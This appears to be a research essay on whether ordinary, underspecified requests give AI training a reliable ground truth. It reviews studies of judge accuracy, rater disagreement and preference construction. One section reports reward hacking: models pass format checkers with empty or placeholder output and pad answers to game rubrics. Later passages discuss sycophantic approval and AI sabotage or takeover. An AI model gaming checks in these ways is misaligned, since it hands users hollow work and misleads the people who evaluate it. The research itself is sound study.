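| Judge | Worse response breaks only hard constraints | Worse response breaks only soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
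| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Some figures are far below the 50% that guessing would give, presumably because a judge gets no credit for giving both responses the same verdict.

Even the combined judge was right on fewer than six pairs in ten, but it worked well as a reward. Training with it on about 22,000 instructions raised TULU 3 SFT, an open model, from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval's strict prompt-level score and from 63.0% to 72.0% on CFBench, which tests a wider range of constraints. An unreliable signal can evidently train a model if enough of its errors cancel out.

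Errors don't cancel out when the judge leaves out some of the constraints. With code as the only judge, the same model still improved on IFEval, to 74.7%, but fell to 59.0% on CFBench, below its starting score. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, which code didn't check, so the reward left out most of what the instructions asked for.

### Passing the check without doing the task

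Models trained on checkers can also learn to meet the constraints and neglect the task. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, describe a request for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", which a model can pass by returning "<<title>>" itself. They wrote trap prompts to detect this and similar tricks, such as filling a list with empty entries or repeating a letter to reach a word count. When scripts were the only judge, the rate at which the model used these tricks on the trap prompts reached 65.7% during training. Adding an automated judge that checks only whether the response does what the user intended cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60% in their main comparison. One model trained without that judge scored 90.0% on IFEval, above the best model trained with it, so the benchmark rewarded the tricks too.

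*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* measures the trade-off by training small open models in five configurations with checkers as the reward. On average, the share of constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol graded from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Larger models have the same problem. When a prompt required exactly five numbers in the response, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to a question it had answered well without that constraint.

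The paper's remedy is a bonus for responses that would also be likely answers to the request without its constraints. When the bonus had no limit, one model learned to exploit it by writing long, repetitive text, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The final method pays the bonus only when the likelihood falls between two reference values. It kept quality at 4.59, but constraint satisfaction reached only 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as with checkers alone.

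Models can exploit rubrics in the same way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on rubric verdicts and had three stronger models regrade its responses. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

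The better judge didn't fix the rubric. With the rubric, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things a response should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Similarly, a model trained on a rubric for the tenant's letter could learn to add so many demands and complaints that a landlord might not finish reading it.

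These comparisons use AI judges both to train the model and to check the result. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also uses a stronger judge to detect this kind of gaming, warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. It may have better medical knowledge than the training judge, but it has no more information about what the requester wanted.

### Which errors training can average out

The claim that near-term requests give a good training signal holds up well when requests are clear and judges make independent mistakes. Raters who are right 82% of the time are accurate enough, and less accurate automated judges have produced real gains. Developers can make the signal more accurate by using more raters or more examples.

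More raters and examples don't help when raters reward something other than what requesters want. If most raters misread a phrase, or if a rubric omits accuracy, extra data makes the model repeat the mistake more consistently. Correcting the mistake takes information the raters don't have, such as the requester's own verdict or the context of the request.

Rater disagreement is a poor measure of the size of this problem. If every rater took "next Friday" to mean the following week, they would agree perfectly, but 40% of requesters would still get the wrong date.

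Developers could measure the gap by asking a sample of requesters to judge the responses to their own requests, then comparing those judgments with the votes of larger and larger panels. If the raters' errors are independent, agreement should rise quickly with panel size, as it does from 82% to 99% in the table of votes. If agreement levels off well short of that, adding more raters will not close the remaining gap.

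## Do underspecified requests bring back the ground-truth problem of long-run values?

Asking requesters to judge responses to their own requests would expose mistakes that raters share, but only if the requesters can say what they want. Few people know what they want for the distant future, which is one reason to doubt that anyone could check whether an AI had learned it. On the evidence so far, near-term requests, such as for a spreadsheet or a logo, have this problem much less often, because the missing detail is usually something that a particular person knows or can soon decide, though some ordinary requests are exceptions.

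### Why near-term requests looked easier

Alignment researchers distinguish two ways for an AI to learn what a person wants. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns her preferences about long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if she died. In narrow value learning, it learns only what she is trying to get done now, such as fixing a bug without introducing new ones or booking a Tuesday appointment without inconveniencing anyone.

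The ambitious version needs answers that people don't have, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. There may be no single thing a person wants on such questions. Defenders of the narrow version admit that everyday preferences can also be inconsistent or incomplete. They ask only that the AI do at least as well as a human would, and that it make improvements people would reliably recognize.

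That lower standard helps raters, because "Did this do as well as a competent person would have?" can have an answer even when "Is this exactly what the user wanted?" doesn't. GDPval's graders answered a question similar to the first when they compared a model's work with a professional's, but they still agreed only about 71% of the time.

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) applies a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Herd proposes that the AI's central goal should be to do what the person in charge means and to check before doing anything consequential. It would have to learn what people tend to mean by what they say, but not everything they want. Herd compares it to a good employee, who won't arrange a month's leave for the boss without asking, even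 if the boss clearly needs it. People could then work out what they want for the far future as they go, so nobody would have to solve ethics before launching the AI.

Herd later became less confident. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he wrote that the approach looked harder than he had thought, though probably still easier than full value alignment. He lists four problems, and ambiguous instructions aren't among them:

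- An AI set on its current instruction may resist anyone who tries to change it.
- It may not know whose instructions count, or may obey a user who tricks it.
- Many people might each control a powerful AI and give it foolish or malicious orders.
- Training that mixes instruction following with other aims has unpredictable effects.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, makes a related argument in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He accepts that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with enough power, the resulting world could be nearly worthless by human standards, so such an AI would need exactly the right values. But he thinks safe instruction following allows "a much greater degree of 'error tolerance'" because it depends mostly on the AI refusing certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, and much less on the AI sharing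 anyone's picture of a good future. He compares this to a program that classifies pictures of cats, which can differ from people on odd images, as people differ from each other, and still be reliable enough to use.

Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue goals over several years. Such an AI might obey all its prohibitions and still find a harmful way to reach its goals.

### The objection

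*Intent alignment seems incoherent*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this easier target isn't really there. Applied to judging responses, the argument has three steps:

1. Nearly every request leaves gaps.
2. Filling a gap correctly takes a view of what the requester cares about.
3. So judging whether a response filled it correctly takes the same kind of judgment as working out what people ultimately value.

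A developer who says "Optimize this processor" hasn't said how far the AI should go or what it may sacrifice. The AI can ask, but the reply will be in ordinary language with gaps of its own, so the AI has to decide when to stop asking. It also has to settle trade-offs, such as brevity against completeness when someone wants a summary that leaves out nothing important. The post argues that an AI that handled all this well would in effect be carrying out people's "coherent extrapolated volition", an old proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

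Herd replied that he means short-term intent, roughly following instructions as the person intended them. He agreed that aligning an AI to long-term intent makes little sense, because people don't have many long-term intentions. The post's author doubted that shortening the horizon helps, and asked what the AI should do if a programmer hijacked the channel that carries its instructions. That is a real difficulty, but it concerns who sent the request, and even a fully specified request can come from an impostor.

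### How common gaps are, and how many matter

The first step is true if any omission counts as underspecification. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that earlier linguistics research identified underspecification as a common feature of human language. Estimates vary widely for gaps serious enough that experts notice them. Professionals called 8% of GDPval's tasks underspecified, while physicians found missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the prompts of 40% of the HealthBench cases they classified. GDPval's tasks are careful briefs and HealthBench's cases are health conversations, so neither is a sample of everything people ask an AI to do.

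Many gaps in a request do no harm. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines conversations in which one person directs another to build something in a virtual world. Speakers often seemed to leave a phrase ambiguous on purpose, for brevity, and spelling it out wouldn't have helped with the task. But in one case the builder went ahead without asking what "the same thing" meant, then discovered that a lot of the work had to be mirrored.

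Factual questions give a rough measure of how often missing information changes the verdict. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the words that identified what a question was about, and five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the altered prompts. In 469 cases, a model answered both the full and the altered version. Removing the words turned 97 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, which changed the verdict in 25% of these cases. The true effect is probably larger, since the models may have asked about the worst gaps, and the comparison excludes those cases.

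The effect of an underspecified request also depends on what is missing. In the study by Huang and colleagues, missing or ambiguous goals often stopped agents from finishing the task, while unclear context mainly caused extra work. Agents with unclear context used about 66,600 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than they did with full instructions, presumably to find the missing information.

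### Facts, custom and values

The second step is the weakest, because a gap can often be filled without knowing what the requester cares about. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates unclear requests from clear ones that lack information about the case. For example, a patient may ask a clear question that no doctor could answer without ordering a test, and knowing the patient's values wouldn't supply the result.

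The tennis club secretary's request, "Clean up this spreadsheet", has several gaps of this sort. Some are questions of fact, such as whether there are two J. Patels and whether the club must keep the records of departed members. Others are matters of custom, such as whether to put all the dates in one format. The remaining gap is her purpose. She may want a list for the noticeboard or one for the treasurer, and she can say which.

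In practice, convention seems to fill many of the gaps in underspecified requests. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that developers had already written. When they left those requirements out, models still met 65.2% of them by default. Yang and colleagues suggest that model developers have trained their models to follow the most universal conventions, such as opening with a summary.

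The study of research agents by Wen, Dong and colleagues gives some idea of how often missing details are preferences. When researchers revised their questions, they added details about scope, such as a time period or place, in 45% of cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. These categories overlap and together cover 94% of cases, so in about 61% the researcher added scope or terminology but no preference. Leaving out scope or technical terms also lowered scores more than leaving out preferences, which often had no statistically significant effect. That comparison is of limited use, though, because benchmark questions rarely state preferences, and only 27 of the 500 questions from one benchmark had any to remove.

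How to fill some gaps in a request does depend on what the person cares about. How hard the tenant's letter should press her landlord depends on how willing she is to risk a quarrel for a lower rent. That can't be settled by rule or convention, but she can probably say.

The objection is stronger for deciding when to stop asking questions. That depends partly on how bad a wrong guess would be for the requester, so the AI needs some idea of what she would mind. An AI that doesn't know the tenant dreads quarrels will ask too little about tone.

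A rough idea is usually enough, though. An AI doesn't need a theory of what makes a life go well to ask before deleting the club's only records. It has to know that deletion is permanent and that people mind losing records. The questions don't have to go on forever, either. If each answer settled four-fifths of the remaining doubt, a 40% chance of guessing wrong would fall to 8% after one question and under 2% after two. Asking would be hopeless only if every answer raised as many important questions as it settled. That doesn't seem to happen in the software experiments, where the best model reached 89% of its full-information score by asking.

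### Who can settle the verdict

The third step assumes that judging a response is as hard as producing one, but the secretary may see at a glance that something is wrong even if she can't list everything she wants. How much this helps depends on who can decide whether the response followed the request, and when.

| Who settles it | Example | Was there an answer before the response existed? | What a rater can do |
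|---|---|---|---|
| A program | A letter under 200 words | Yes, apart from conventions on counting words | Run the program |
| The requester, who recognizes the answer | "Clean up this spreadsheet" | Yes, in her purpose or the club's rules | Guess it, and be right or wrong |
| The requester, who decides on seeing the result | "Design a logo for the club" | Only in part | Predict what she will choose |
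| Neither the requester nor a rater, at least for now | "Write a flood-defence policy for the next fifty years" | For some parts, but out of reach | Check the parts that are within reach |

Economists sort goods in a similar way. A buyer can examine clothes before paying for them, can judge a restaurant only after eating there, and may never know whether some services were worth the money.

Suppose the secretary wants to keep the rows for departed members because the treasurer needs them, but didn't think to say so. She could write down her answer before the AI does anything, and it would still be her answer after she opened the file. A rater who approves deleting those rows is wrong, even if every other rater agrees.

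The logo is different if she has no design in mind, because she might choose a racket over a pair of initials even though no earlier fact about her made the racket correct. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of decision research, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. The review opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first umpire's approach fits the spreadsheet, while the third's fits the logo when she has no design in mind.

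Slovic's evidence includes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they set a higher price on the second bet about 88% of the time. Among players who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second one higher. Which bet a player "preferred" therefore depended on how the researchers asked. The same may be true of logos, since people could choose one of two designs but give the other a higher mark out of ten.

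Later experimenters eliminated the effect in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has commissioned twenty logos may well have a settled standard that a first-time client lacks.

Requesters with a technical task can also be more like the logo client than they expect. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded an AI's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets, using criteria they had chosen or approved. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. The participants needed criteria to start grading, but they had to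 grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were.

Some requirements for a logo are still settled before the secretary sees any designs. The club's name has to be spelled correctly, and the design has to be legible on a shirt. Raters can reject bad logos on grounds the secretary would have accepted in advance, even if nobody can say which of the good ones is right.

The flood policy is hard to grade for two reasons. Whether a sea wall will survive the storms of the 2070s is a factual question, but the answer will come too late to grade the response. The policy also depends on how much today's taxpayers should spend to protect people who aren't born yet, a question about long-run values that is no easier when the request to the AI is a single sentence. The council that made the request can check the arithmetic and the law, but those checks aren't enough to judge the policy.

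There can be a ground truth even when the requester can't judge the answer. Someone who asks about a drug dose may not know whether the answer is right, but a physician does. The problem is harder when there is no expert to consult, or when experts disagree about the aims as well as the facts.

### Compared with long-run values

| Request | Is there someone to ask? | When does the answer come? | Can people undo an error? |
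|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Nobody needs to ask | At once | Yes, by shortening the letter |
| Spreadsheet | The secretary | When she opens the file, or when she misses a row | Yes, if someone kept the original |
| Logo | The secretary | On sight, though she may go off it | Yes, until the club prints the shirts |
| Fifty-year policy | The council, but not future residents | Partly now, partly over decades | Only some errors |
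| Long-run values | People alive now, who disagree and may not know | Perhaps never | Perhaps not, if a powerful AI has acted on them |

The logo has no correct answer in advance, but on all three points it is close to the spreadsheet and far from long-run values. Having no fact to match matters less when the person who decides is present, decides within minutes and can change her mind next week. A clear request can also lead to a permanent error, for example if an AI sends money to the wrong account.

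Herd and Carlsmith both rely on people being able to correct mistakes as they go. A small mistake in training can spread, as when a model learns the majority's reading of "next Friday" and gets the date wrong for 40% of users, but developers can retrain the model once they notice. Carlsmith is much more worried about errors that would let an AI escape human control, because nobody could safely test for them or try again afterwards. He thinks it is an open question which flaws in a training signal lead to which kinds of danger. A model that learned to cheat on tasks because its judges missed the cheating wouldn't necessarily try to seize power.

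He also expects that many of the worst actions, such as sabotage or an attempt to take over the world, would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. If so, judges can recognize them without resolving subtle ambiguities in the instructions. For example, judges who disagree about the tone of the tenant's letter could still agree that the AI shouldn't have broken into the landlord's email.

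### Raters who stand in, and requesters who approve too easily

Most of these advantages belong to the requester, but developers mostly use raters, who are poor at guessing her verdict. In *PersonaCUABench*, where AI models play users with detailed needs, two people rated about 990 of the agents' results from 1 to 5. Each gave the same rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), outsiders who rated users' satisfaction in conversations with recommendation chatbots agreed only weakly with one another (alpha 0.28). Pooling several annotators raised the ratings' reliability from 0.30 to 0.69, but a stable average can still differ from what the users felt.

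Automated judges do better, but they still miss many dissatisfied users. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) tested 26 models on 2,000 responses from a Chinese AI assistant, half of which had satisfied the user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time. It recognized 89.1% of the satisfied users but only 61.5% of the dissatisfied ones. The researchers inferred some of the dissatisfaction from behavior, such as repeating a question, so a few of the labels may be wrong.

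The same study helps explain why developers use stand-ins, since requesters often reacted to responses but rarely stated a verdict. In a sample of about 40,000 conversations, the researchers counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, but only 65 explicit dislikes.

These results are stronger evidence that raters can miss the right answer than that no right answer exists. In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated user had the full description of its need, and its ratings separated successful results from failed ones better than the outside raters' did. Giving raters that description would probably help, but nobody has such a description for long-run values.

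The requester can also be wrong to approve the result. The secretary might open a tidy file, thank the AI, and find out in spring that one of the Patels never received a bill. Her first judgment was wrong by her own standards, so the spreadsheet has a ground truth that even she can miss. An AI trained on first impressions would learn to produce files that look tidy, whether or not they are correct.

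People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines collections of human preferences, including Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions. AI graders flagged the preferred answer as inappropriately agreeable more often than the rejected one, by 7 to 11 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and one other collection, and by 1.5 to 3.4 points in a third. The three graders agreed only moderately on which answers to flag (kappas of 0.39 to 0.52), but all found a gap in the same direction. The gap is modest, but collecting more votes wouldn't remove it.

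*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the harder problem that an AI may help create the approval it is supposed to earn, because people may form preferences while they use it. User satisfaction then can't show whether the system respected people's wishes or shaped them. This affects the logo more than the spreadsheet. If the AI shows the secretary three logos with rackets and none with initials, it has partly made her choice for her, and she may be happy with it. Clients of human designers also choose among designs someone else drew up, so one logo is little cause for concern. But an AI that shaped millions of people's views about how to live in the same way would be changing the long-run values it was meant to serve.

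### How far the objection goes

The objection shows that not every near-term request has a ground truth. It doesn't show that near-term requests are in the same position as long-run values, because its second step is true of only some gaps in a request and its third step leaves out the requester.

There is still a ground truth when a program can check the verdict, when the verdict depends on a fact, or when the requester had an answer in mind but left it out of the request. In those cases, if raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and better information can show who. The spreadsheet is one of these cases, even though raters may judge it badly.

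For a logo, and probably for much creative work, the requester's verdict is the only standard beyond some basic requirements. Developers can still train on that verdict, but they should treat raters' votes as forecasts of what she will choose. Even if a panel votes 9 to 1 for the racket, she can pick the initials without making a mistake.

The problem of long-run values returns in requests like the flood policy, where the people who asked can't judge the result and people disagree about the right trade-off. It also returns, less visibly, when an AI has influenced the preferences people use to judge it. Nobody has sorted a representative sample of real requests into these groups, so their relative sizes are unknown.

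A request's time horizon alone is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. Carlsmith points out that people may be unable to evaluate an AI that takes many complicated actions in a field they don't understand, and that tasks lasting many months are hard to use in training. An AI could finish a task of the first kind in an afternoon, and the requester could still be unable to tell whether it had done what she asked.
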